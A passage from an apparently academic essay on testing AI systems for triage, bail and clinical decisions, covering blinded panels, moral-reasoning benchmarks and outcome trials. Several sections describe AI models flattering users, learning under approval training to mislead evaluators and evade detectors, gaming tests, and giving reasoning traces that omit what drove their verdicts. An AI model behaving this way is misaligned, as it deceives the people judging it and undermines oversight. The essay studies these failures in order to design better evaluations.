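In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either defended or criticised what they had done. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that Cheng and colleagues had instructed to take one side or the other. Participants who received support became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also rated the replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the adviser more.

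A majority on Reddit can be wrong, so some of those participants may have been right not to apologise. But the finding about trust doesn't depend on who was right, because Cheng and colleagues assigned the supportive and critical replies at random. Participants often described the supportive AI as "objective" or "fair", although it had only repeated their own view.

In a preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) took supportive replies from GPT-4o and had it write critical ones in the same style. They also made a warmer, more casual version of each. The warmer tone did not significantly change how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Style therefore did not cause the main effect, and making every reply equally formal would have left it in place.

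A blinded panel is less exposed to flattery than these participants were, because its members usually judge decisions about other people's patients and the AI has no information about who will read its plan. But a model can still learn to tell a whole profession what it likes to hear, for example that blood pressure is a good guide to blood loss. The risk is greater in experiments such as In the Moment's, where developers deliberately match the AI to the priorities of the person who will judge it.

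Developers have already had to reverse a change of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Users could see the flattery, but they would have had more trouble noticing a model that had only become better at defending its mistakes.

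### When the test becomes the target

If armies and hospitals accepted a blinded test as sufficient for deployment, developers would have a strong reason to train for it. The most direct method would be to collect experts' ratings of past decisions and use them as the reward. Some of the improvement in test scores would be real, since experts often recognise better care. The rest would come from whatever else pleases experts, and the scores would not show how much came from each.

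Recruiting a new panel for the final test would help only if its members had different weaknesses from the panel used in training. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward came from the preferences of chatbot users unconnected to the 35 readers, yet the model misled those readers more often after training. A system trained on the approval of one group of intensive-care doctors could similarly learn arguments that persuade most others.

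Selection can have the same effect without further training. Shapira and colleagues analyse best-of-N, a method in which a model writes several answers and a program picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Volokh's AI judge, which issues the most persuasive opinion it can write, works much the same way. Suppose one draft in ten contains a fallacy that readers find more convincing than any honest argument. If the program picks the most convincing of 16 drafts, about 81% of the opinions it issues will contain the fallacy.

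Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an unsuitable system will pass. Even a sound equivalence test may give such a system a 5% chance of passing. A developer who submitted 20 of them, with independent chances, would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The organisers should therefore limit the number of attempts, publish the failures, and keep both the cases and the panel's ratings away from the developers.

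Training for indistinguishability could make a system worse as well as more persuasive. A system could make the panel less accurate at telling it from experts by copying experts' omissions or adding the small mistakes people expect from each other. Training for equal trust at least gives the developer a reason to remove mistakes that evaluators notice.

### Hiding the rationale

The simplest defence is to show evaluators only the verdict, as the MYCIN study did with its prescriptions. The system then can't sway them with an invented statistic or a moving paragraph about the bystander. But evaluators also can't learn that the plan depends on a misread blood test, or that it departs from custom for a good reason. Without seeing the reasoning, they are likely to accept the verdicts they would have given themselves, so the test measures whether the system agrees with them rather than whether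 it can be trusted.

Evaluators could instead judge each verdict before reading the rationale and again afterwards. If acceptance of sound plans rises from 60% to 80% and acceptance of unsound ones stays at 20%, the rationales have helped the panel to judge. If acceptance of unsound plans also rises, to 40%, the rationales are making plans more convincing whether or not they are sound. This comparison requires some cases in which the organisers know which plans are unsound. It doesn't show whether a rationale describes how the system actually reached its verdict.

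### Fixing the format

A fixed form is a compromise between a bare verdict and an open-ended essay. It might have spaces for the first treatment, the dose, the most important finding and the main risk, with a few words allowed for each. This removes most differences in length and tone while keeping some facts that evaluators can check. It also removes conditional advice, such as what to do if the patient's pressure falls, unless the form has a place for it. And a box marked "allergies" would prompt a system to check for them when it might otherwise forget, a prompt it may not get on the battlefield.

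The form can even change the AI's decision. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' moral choices could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". A system might treat the thief first on one form and the bystander first on another. Researchers should vary the labels and the order of the options before the test, and use the same form in the field as in the test. A form also doesn't remove patterns in the decisions themselves, such as the AI's longer lists of orders in the primary-care study.

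### Rewriting both sources in one style

Researchers could have an editor or a language model rewrite every rationale in the same style, to remove differences in vocabulary, grammar and tone while keeping the argument. Cheng and colleagues' matched replies show that a model can write opposite verdicts in a similar style, but rewriting a clinical note is riskier. A medic's "probably stable, recheck soon" could become "the patient is stable", which removes a warning. The rewriter might also repair a gap in the reasoning that evaluators should see.

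No style is neutral, either. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) analysed three collections of people's choices between chatbot replies with similar meanings. In one collection, a friendlier style gave a reply 29% higher odds of being chosen. In another, figurative language raised the odds by 58%, and in the third, a more authoritative tone lowered them by 11%. A house style that suits surgeons might therefore put off nurses.

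Rewriting is more informative as an experiment than as a correction. A separate group of experts could first check that the rewriting had not changed the medical content. Researchers could then show some evaluators the originals and others the rewritten versions. If the AI's advantage disappeared in the rewritten versions, its style probably explained much of the evaluators' trust. If the advantage remained, the evaluators must have been responding to something else, which could be better judgement or, as in the Reddit conflicts, agreement with the reader.

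### Planting known errors

None of these changes shows whether evaluators can recognise a bad decision. To find out, organisers can include some decisions they know to be wrong. Jones and Bergen did something similar by including ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, as a check on their participants. People took ELIZA for the human only 23% of the time, so they were not just guessing. But a program that repeats stock phrases is much easier to spot than a plausible dose that is too high, so a medical panel needs some errors that are easy to spot and some that are hard.

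The results would also help to interpret a clean record. The earlier limit of about 1% after 300 clean cases holds only if the panel notices every harmful decision. If it notices only half, as measured with planted errors, the limit is about 2%. In the first experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers rejected 59% of wrong answers before the model's training and 35% afterwards. At those rates, the limit would be about 1.7% before training and 2.9% afterwards.

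Planting errors removes no evidence, but it takes evaluators' time and may make them more suspicious than they would be at work. Its main weakness is that people tend to plant the errors they already know to look for. After training, the programming model made fewer of those common errors, and its remaining errors were harder to find.

Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with an automated detector that examined a model's internal activity. Such detectors had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that researchers had trained to write them, but on the model trained for approval, the detector did little better than guessing. They concluded that a method which detects deliberately induced misleading behaviour may not detect the kind that arises from ordinary training.

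It would be better to show the panel the system's own mistakes, such as diagnoses that a later laboratory result proved wrong, with their original rationales. The organisers should mix in real mistakes by human experts. If the panel accepts AI and expert decisions equally often overall, but catches 80% of the experts' mistakes and only 50% of the AI's, that would be a reason for concern.

Researchers can plant an error only in a question that has a right answer. They can add a drug allergy to the thief's record, but they cannot plant an error in a judgment about whether the thief's conduct should matter. For that judgment, they could have the system argue for each verdict and show each half of the panel one of the arguments. Without a rationale, perhaps 60% of experts would accept "thief first" and 40% "bystander first". If about 85% accepted whichever verdict the system argued for, its ability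 to argue would explain much of their approval, and that approval would be weak evidence of which casualty to treat first.

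## Studies of reasoning rather than verdicts

If experts will accept whichever verdict a system argues for, their approval reveals little about how the system decides. Researchers have tried to examine the decision process by grading the reasons a system gives, changing details of a case to see whether the changes affect the verdict as they should, and inspecting the activity inside the model.

These methods differ in how easily a system can game them. Graders might rate the weighted die's reasons highly if each roll came with a sensible paragraph, but the die would fail once researchers repeated a case several times.

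### Grading the reasons

*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, is a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas with criteria for judging how well someone reasons about them. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. A language model checks which criteria a piece of reasoning meets.

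The score is meant to be independent of the verdict, which makes the method attractive for contested decisions. To test this independence, Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of a maximum of 1.

They then graded 14 models from 2025 on their thinking traces, the working that a reasoning model writes out before its answer.

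| What the criteria covered | Criteria satisfied on average |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Setting out clear, supported steps | 53.6% |
| Explaining how the considerations weigh against each other | 47.9% |
| Helping someone to act | 50.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% |

In the thief case, a model would do well on the first row by mentioning both urgency and conduct, but to do well on the third it would have to explain why one outweighs the other.

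Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same company. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, a low score may reflect unwritten reasoning rather than poor reasoning. Some companies also release only a summary of the reasoning trace, so the graders never saw the original.

In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), six language models and members of the public answered questions about 12 published dilemmas, including which facts mattered morally, how much each mattered and what else they would want to know. Another 590 people graded the answers by comparing them in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any question, and four did significantly better at identifying the relevant facts.

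Published dilemmas make the relevant facts easy to find, because they leave out incidental details and use words such as "steal" that signal what is at stake. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new cases with more neutral wording and with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at finding the relevant facts.

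The largest drop was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper's estimates imply that graders would prefer its answer to a member of the public's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The decline is modest, and the human answers were better than typical. The researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer.

Professional philosophers did no better than the public. Training in ethics may add little in such cases, or graders without that training may be unable to recognise what it adds. Kilov and colleagues also did not correct for differences in style, so some graders may have rewarded the writing rather than the reasoning. The experiment still gives reason for caution about triage, because a medic's record is much more like the cluttered cases than the published ones.

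### A dispute over the criteria

Seth Lazar, who co-wrote *Discerning What Matters*, has since argued that the pessimism about models went too far. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) gave models the same task as MoReBench's experts, writing criteria for judging an answer. On 100 dilemmas, the criteria from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers scored only 68% to 72%. The models could apparently identify many considerations that they left out when simply asked about a dilemma.

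Zhu and Lazar also blame the experts' criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without favouring one line of argument. A language model flagged 44% of the criteria as breaking this rule and rewrote them, and a second model reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of that rise was inevitable, since a more general criterion is easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on the rewritten criteria, less than three points below the best model. Scores that close together are little help in choosing a system to make decisions about casualties. One could test the rewritten criteria on the deliberately weak arguments that MoReBench's experts wrote for comparison. If those also scored close to 90, the rewriting would have made the criteria too lenient to detect bad reasoning.

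MoReBench's own data give Zhu and Lazar some support. The experts' strong arguments scored little more than half the maximum under the original criteria, so a model that scores well below the maximum is not necessarily worse than a philosopher.

The ranking of models also depends on whether researchers grade thinking traces or final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking traces satisfied only 26.9% of the criteria about weighing considerations, the lowest figure of the 14 models. But it ranked first of 13 when Zhu and Lazar scored final answers against the original criteria. An army would therefore reject Gemini 2.5 Pro if it graded the traces, but choose it if it graded the answers.

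The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether models can identify what matters. Zhu and Lazar make a good case that they can, at least in tidy written dilemmas. They accept that such criteria cannot show whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it. A system could earn credit for listing urgency, conduct, distance and supplies, then choose between the thief and the bystander at random.

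### Changing the case

Researchers can test whether a system's reasons are connected to its verdict without grading its prose. Suppose one system treats the thief first and says that urgency decides the order, while another treats the bystander first and says that conduct decides it. Researchers can use each reason to predict how that system should respond when the record changes.

| Change to the record | If urgency decides | If conduct decides |
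|---|---|---|
| Swap which casualty has the more urgent wounds | Verdict changes | Verdict stays |
| Swap which casualty committed the robbery | Verdict stays | Verdict changes |
| Mention a foul smell in the street | Verdict stays | Verdict stays |
| Relabel the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "A" and "B" | Verdict stays | Verdict stays |

People who disagree about whom to treat first can still use this test, because it compares each system with its own stated reason. They only have to agree that a smell or a label should not matter.

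The earlier finding that labels can change a model's moral choices came from dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one group or another. Oh and Demberg tested four open models with 16 versions of the same prompt. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of the dilemmas.

They also found that a preference for a label can look like a moral value. In an earlier study's data, "Case 1" favoured pets in about three-quarters of the conflicts between pets and humans, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to value pets more than people.

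Those models are now old, and some of their inconsistency may have been randomness, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured that randomness by running cases three times. Repeated runs of the same model gave different verdicts 4% to 13% of the time. Slightly rewording 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit reversed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, but changing the point of view from which the story was told reversed 24.3%.

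A hospital might therefore worry less about typing errors than about who wrote the referral. But some of those reversals after a change of narrator may have been reasonable, because a first-person account may reveal regret or self-interest that a neutral summary omits.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short emotional passages to dilemmas. The passages were irrelevant to the decision, such as an account of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. In ambiguous dilemmas, they shifted a model's probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect. Three of the four models were small, and the effects were consistently weaker for the fourth, GPT-4.1.

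The same passages had less effect on eight models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked each model to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then added Shaw and colleagues' passages, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories, and measured how similar in meaning the new lists were to the old ones. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases, so the models still picked out much the same features.

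This is good evidence that newer models do not lose track of a case whenever noise is added, but weaker evidence that they never miss a decisive fact. Suppose a list has ten features whose closest matches would each normally score 0.86, but noise makes the model omit the drug allergy, whose closest remaining match scores 0.61. The average falls only to 0.835, still far above the level for unrelated cases. Kilov and colleagues also combined three answers to each version before comparing the versions. A model that included the allergy in only half its answers would include it in at least one of three 87.5% of the time, but a deployed system might answer only once.

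Shaw and colleagues measured verdicts, while Kilov and colleagues measured lists of features, so their results are compatible. A model could list urgency and conduct every time and still weigh them differently after reading about a foul smell. The two studies also tested different models, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from better models rather than the different measure.

Kilov and colleagues point out that a model would also appear perfectly stable if it gave the same generic list for every case. A good test therefore includes changes that should reverse the verdict, like the altered beard and mosquito scenarios described earlier. *ProMoral-Bench* includes a set of minimal edits that test whether models preserve or reverse their moral judgements.

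Developers can also train models for stability. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed a model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training in moral argument and 6.6% afterwards. But when the researchers presented conflicts from each party's side, the model agreed with whoever was telling the story in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards. An army that publishes the kinds of changes it will test should expect developers to remove those inconsistencies first, so it should keep some kinds secret.

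### Stated reasons and the actual process

When someone asks a model why it chose the thief, it can write a plausible answer from the record and the verdict, much as an outsider could. A rationale is faithful if it describes what influenced the verdict.

Thinking traces seem more promising, since the model writes them before it answers. But the model may reach a conclusion early and use the trace to justify it, or leave out an influence altogether. Researchers can test for this by planting a hint, such as a note that a senior surgeon prefers option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether the note appears in the trace. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used planted hints and found that models often relied on them without saying so.

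Shaw and colleagues found a similar pattern in moral judgements, though they were not testing faithfulness. On longer personal conflicts from Reddit, irrelevant passages shifted the probability of some verdicts by up to 28 percentage points on average. The moral values the models cited in their reasons did not vary significantly with the passage. Someone who read only the reasons might therefore have seen no sign that a passage about a picnic or a bad smell had affected the verdict. The evidence is indirect, because a program sorted the reasons into five broad kinds of value and could have missed subtler changes.

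Sometimes the trace shows the influence. With reasoning switched on, one small model wrote that an earlier unpleasant experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and it factored this in when choosing what the user would do. A developer who read that could see that the model was predicting how people behave instead of deciding what they ought to do. Traces are therefore more useful for finding faults in a model's reasoning than for proving that it has none.

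MoReBench's comparison of traces and final answers does not settle the matter. Across 14 models, the correlation between the quality of traces and the quality of answers was 0.21, or 0.47 after the researchers adjusted for length. With so few models, the true adjusted correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.8. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the traces are faithful. A model could argue in its trace for treating the thief and in its answer for treating the bystander, and both would score highly if the arguments were excellent.

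### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to study a model's reasoning without relying on what it writes. A language model turns the text of a case into long lists of numbers, which each layer of the network transforms. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers that appear when a particular idea is present. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the verdict changes.

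Shaw and colleagues cite research by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), which found such patterns for emotions and reported evidence that those for desperation may drive models towards unethical actions. Researchers could use the same approach in the thief case. If a system gave urgency as its only reason, they could suppress its internal pattern for the thief's guilt. A change of verdict would be strong evidence that guilt had affected the decision.

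An unchanged verdict would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have found only one of several patterns that represent guilt, or the system might be relying on something they had not thought to test, such as the thief's age. The automated detector that Wen and colleagues tried had a related weakness, since it was unreliable on faults that researchers had not created on purpose.

Researchers cannot yet trace everything a large model does between reading a patient's record and choosing a treatment. Interpretability is therefore more useful for investigating a particular suspicion than for certifying that a system reasons well. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a hospital may not have if it buys the system from a company.

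### Reasons people share and decisions they reject

Even unfaithful reasons may affect whom people trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a November 2026 study by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, measured this by separating an adviser's reasons from its recommendation. The 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

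In one dilemma, someone must choose between attending a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the advisers gave these arguments.

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the participant's reasons only | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |
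| Shares both | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Shares the decision only | Go to the party | Attending strengthens your reputation | 29% |

People thus preferred advice that started from their own values but reached a different conclusion. They may have wanted to hear the best case against what they were inclined to do. However, the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the recommendation that was assumed to oppose their preference.

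Participants no longer had a clear favourite when they chose advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates. They refused all three advisers in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable, because both used the same six tasks. All the choices were hypothetical.

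Asking a medical panel whose reasoning they would like to hear is therefore a poor substitute for asking whom they would allow to act. A surgeon might welcome an AI's argument for treating the bystander first and still refuse to let it make the decision.

The experiment also shows that a stated value may reveal little about the process behind a decision. The researchers had a language model write a reply for every combination of recommendation and value, so the recommendation came before the reasons. Caring for a friend could justify either going to the party or staying home. Similarly, a system could cite "the duty to save life" whether it chose to treat the thief or the bystander. The phrase would be more informative if the system also had to say what change in the wounds would reverse its decision.

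### When human experts rationalise

Human experts also explain their verdicts after the fact, and irrelevant things affect their judgment. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics dispute whether such experiments are valid. Volokh made a similar point about judges who cannot say why they believed a witness. If armies accept medics whose explanations may not match their thinking, it seems unfair to reject a machine for the same fault.

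This is a good objection to requiring perfectly faithful reasons from an AI, but an unfaithful rationale still isn't evidence, whether it comes from a machine or a medic. Examiners also have a medic's training and supervised work to go on, so they can rely less on the medic's explanations.

The fairest response is to give people the changed cases too. If mentioning a foul smell shifts medics' choices by six percentage points and the system's by two, the system is the steadier decision-maker, even if neither includes the smell in its reasons.

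Such a comparison is much harder to run with people. A medic who has just seen the thief case will recognise it with one detail changed, so each medic should see only one version. If a change lowered the share who treat the thief first from 60% to 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 medics for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Neither limit applies to a machine, so for many changes researchers will know how the machine responds but have only a rough idea of how experts do.

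### When a rationale adds evidence

Suppose two systems give the same verdicts on 200 cases and the same well-written explanation, that the more urgent casualty comes first. A panel would have to rate them equally. Researchers then take 100 of those cases and swap which casualty has the more urgent wounds. One system changes its verdict in 96 of them and the other in 55. The explanation is now some evidence of how the first system decides, because it predicted that system's verdicts in cases the panel had not seen. It tells us little about the second system, which kept its verdict in 45 cases where the explanation implied a change.

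A rationale is also useful when it contains facts that someone can check. For example, an evaluator can check the claim that the casualty has no allergies against the record. But if the only rationale is that the plan "balances urgency with fairness", the evaluator can do little except decide whether that sounds right, and the panel's approval then reflects only its judgement of the writing.

Researchers should therefore ask the system for reasons that can be tested against its later verdicts. Before the test, the system could state which fact decided the case and what change would reverse the verdict. The researchers could then make that change, along with several that should have no effect, and report how often the system's verdicts matched its predictions. They could do this for contested cases without first settling which verdict was right.

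A system can keep all those commitments and still follow a bad rule. A system that wrongly relied on blood pressure, as the medics did, could state that rule openly, move a casualty up the queue whenever the pressure fell, ignore smells and labels, and show the expected pattern inside the model. Fit young casualties would still wait too long for treatment.

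## Evidence from later outcomes and from systems in use

A hospital could discover the mistake about blood pressure without asking an expert, by comparing young casualties' first readings with their condition an hour later.

Many decisions that seem to lack a ground truth have consequences of this kind. If a medic thought the thief's wounds were more urgent, later events can show whether that was correct, though they can't settle whether the thief's conduct should matter. But this evidence often arrives late and usually covers only the option that someone chose.

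### Selective labels

Bail is the standard example of what researchers call the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which consequences they can observe. After an arrest, an American judge may release the person on a promise to return or require a cash deposit. If the judge releases the person, the court can later check whether they came back and whether the police arrested them again. If the judge requires cash, nobody learns what the person would have done after a simple release.

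Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 people, and the police later rearrest 7 of them. An algorithm would release the same 70 and ten more. If the extra ten have records similar to those of the 70, a researcher might expect about one rearrest among them. But the judge may have required cash bail from the ten because of something the records omit, such as a threat shouted in court. The police might rearrest none of the ten or all of them, so the algorithm's true rearrest rate could be anywhere from 9% to 21%.

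### A randomised trial in a bail court

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reduced this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At randomly chosen hearings, the judge received a recommendation for cash bail or release, which a formula produced from the arrested person's age and criminal history. The arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen a recommendation, so it could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

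The invented figures below show why randomisation helps. Each column covers 1,000 hearings.

| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released and not rearrested | 600 | 620 |
| Released and rearrested | 100 | 100 |
| Cash bail required | 300 | 280 |

Because hearings were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge released 20 more such people in the second group, so about 20 fewer must have faced needless bail. Researchers can work this out without knowing how many of the 300 or 280 bail decisions were needless.

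In the real trial, showing the judge the recommendations did not significantly reduce the rate of mistaken decisions, though it raised the judge's agreement with the recommendations by about 5.6 percentage points. The judge went against them in slightly more than 30% of cases.

The formula never decided a case by itself, but the researchers could put limits on how well it would have done. When it disagreed with the judge, it was usually harsher. In those cases the judge had released someone the formula would not have, so the court could see what that person did next. The formula alone would have made worse decisions than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have committed a crime. A language model in the judge's place would also have done worse than the judge.

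The result is weak evidence about what current AI systems could do, because the data are interim and come from one county, and the formula is much simpler than those systems. The trial's design is more useful than its result because it could show that much of the formula's strictness was needless. A blinded panel might well have found that strictness defensible, since some judges are strict.

The trial could not settle how to weigh the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a new system spares 20 people needless bail but releases five more who go on to commit a crime. Someone who considers a crime as bad as three needless bail orders would adopt the system, while someone who considers it as bad as ten would reject it. Experts may still disagree about the right weight, but they would know how many mistakes of each kind the system adds or prevents.

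Medicine could use the same approach. Researchers could randomly assign casualties to different ways of deciding and compare survival between the groups. They would need about 3,200 casualties in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 90% to 92%. A hospital network could run a trial of that size more easily than an army could, but neither should start until earlier tests had shown that serious harm was unlikely.

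### Better on average, worse in complex cases

Average results can also hide the cases where an AI is dangerous. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined an AI system that recommends how to support the circulation of patients with sepsis. Across the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were better than the clinicians' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The patients received only the treatment their clinicians chose, so estimating how they would have fared on the AI's advice requires statistical assumptions.

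The next table uses invented figures to show how both findings can be true. It gives the number of good decisions among 900 routine and 100 complex patients.

| Who decides | Routine | Complex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| AI | 765 | 40 | 805 |
| AI for routine cases, clinicians for complex ones | 765 | 60 | 825 |

The AI is 2.5 points better overall, so it could easily pass a test of average performance, even though it is 20 points worse for complex patients. A test with 200 typical cases would include only about 20 complex ones, and the expected gap on those would be just four decisions. Researchers should therefore set a separate margin for complex cases and include enough of these cases to test whether the AI stays within it.

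The best policy in the table divides the work, so it depends on recognising which cases are complex. An AI that handles complex cases badly may also be bad at recognising them. If the AI chose which cases to refer and recognised only half of the complex ones, the total would fall from 825 to 815.

Sivaraman and colleagues then asked 228 American critical-care physicians to make six complex treatment decisions with help from the AI. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, but would have done so in only 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Less prescriptive advice led to worse decisions, with physicians choosing the best treatment in 42.9%. Sivaraman and colleagues think a definite recommendation, even a poor one, probably prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

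Neither comparison shows how well the physicians would have done without advice. The six cases were also deliberately difficult, so 31.8% is not the system's usual success rate. But a hospital that had let this AI act alone in those cases because it was better on average would have lost the physicians' corrections where patients most needed them.

Comparing an AI with experts working separately would not have predicted the result of either the bail trial or the sepsis experiment, so a hospital that plans to use AI and experts together has to test them together.

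### What physicians know that the algorithm does not

Physicians may correct an AI because they have information it was never given, such as that a patient looks grey or that a relative said the bleeding began days earlier. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether experts use information that is absent from an algorithm's data.

The test puts patients with the same or nearly the same recorded data into pairs. The relevant pairs are those in which a physician admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of them later deteriorated. If physicians used nothing beyond the recorded data, they would have admitted the patient who deteriorated in about half of these pairs. If they did so in 16 of 20 pairs, the probability of doing at least that well by luck would be about 0.6%.

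In the general version, a computer randomly swaps the two decisions within each pair, many times over, and counts the resulting errors. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the swapped versions, the experts probably had extra information. Formally, the test looks for evidence against the assumption

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that once the recorded data X are known, the expert's decision Ŷ provides no further information about what happens to the patient, Y.

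Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Physicians must decide which of these patients to admit, and many use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts about the patient. The score was arguably more accurate than the physicians' own decisions, but the test gave strong evidence that the physicians had information the score lacked.

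These findings are compatible because a person can have information that the score lacks and still use the other information badly. Suppose a physician notices that a patient looks grey and admits them, though the score would send them home, but also admits many healthy patients out of caution. The score could be more accurate overall, and removing the physician would still mean missing the grey patient.

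*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at 3,617 such patients. Among patients with the same score, those whom physicians admitted were generally more likely to suffer a serious problem. This was true just above and below the score at which guidelines recommend admission, where a second opinion matters most. The paper uses the finding to decide when a hospital should ask a physician and when it can rely on the score.

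Selective labels could affect this result too, because admission might prevent a problem or make staff more likely to record one. Alur and colleagues argue that the decision to admit does not change how severe the bleeding already is. The small number of facts, only nine, is a more important limit. An AI that reads the whole record and talks to the patient might have most of the physician's information, so a hospital would have to repeat the test for each new system.

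Blinded reviews of written cases usually miss this advantage. The AI and the evaluators read the same summary, which leaves out whatever the treating physician noticed but did not write down, so they may agree on a plan that the physician would have known was wrong.

### Replacing some doctors but not others

Outcomes can also show which experts an AI should replace. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* compares individual doctors with an algorithm in a Chinese-funded study of health checks for couples planning a pregnancy. The doctors had judged the risk of an abnormal birth, and nationwide records showed how the pregnancies ended. The researchers replaced some doctors' diagnoses with the algorithm's and kept the other doctors'. On data held back for testing, this combination detected more abnormal births and raised fewer false alarms than the doctors alone.

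Replacing only the weaker doctors can improve detection even if the algorithm is no better than the average doctor. Suppose five doctors each detect 60% of problems and five others each detect 90%, while the algorithm detects 75%. Replacing all ten leaves the overall detection rate at 75%, but replacing only the weaker five raises it to 82.5%. A test that compares the AI with the average expert would show a tie in both cases, so it could not identify the better policy.

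The method needs enough cases for each doctor, because a doctor who has seen only 20 couples may look inaccurate through bad luck. It also assumes that the diagnosis had little effect on the outcome. If couples who received a warning postponed pregnancy or took better care, some correct warnings would look like false alarms.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has taken a different approach to autonomy, which relies on the AI's agreement with physicians and gradually reduces their review. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first state-approved programme in the United States that lets an AI legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. Doctronic, a private company, runs the service.

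The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician. It can handle about 190 common drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants, but cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

In October 2025, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed a contract that reduces physicians' involvement over three stages (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*).

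| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

This order is sensible because the early stages expose few patients to an error before a physician can catch it. The third stage is the weak point. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, 10,000 renewals would harm about ten patients. A 5% sample would have only a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance. Harm outside the sample would have to be found through reports from patients and pharmacists.

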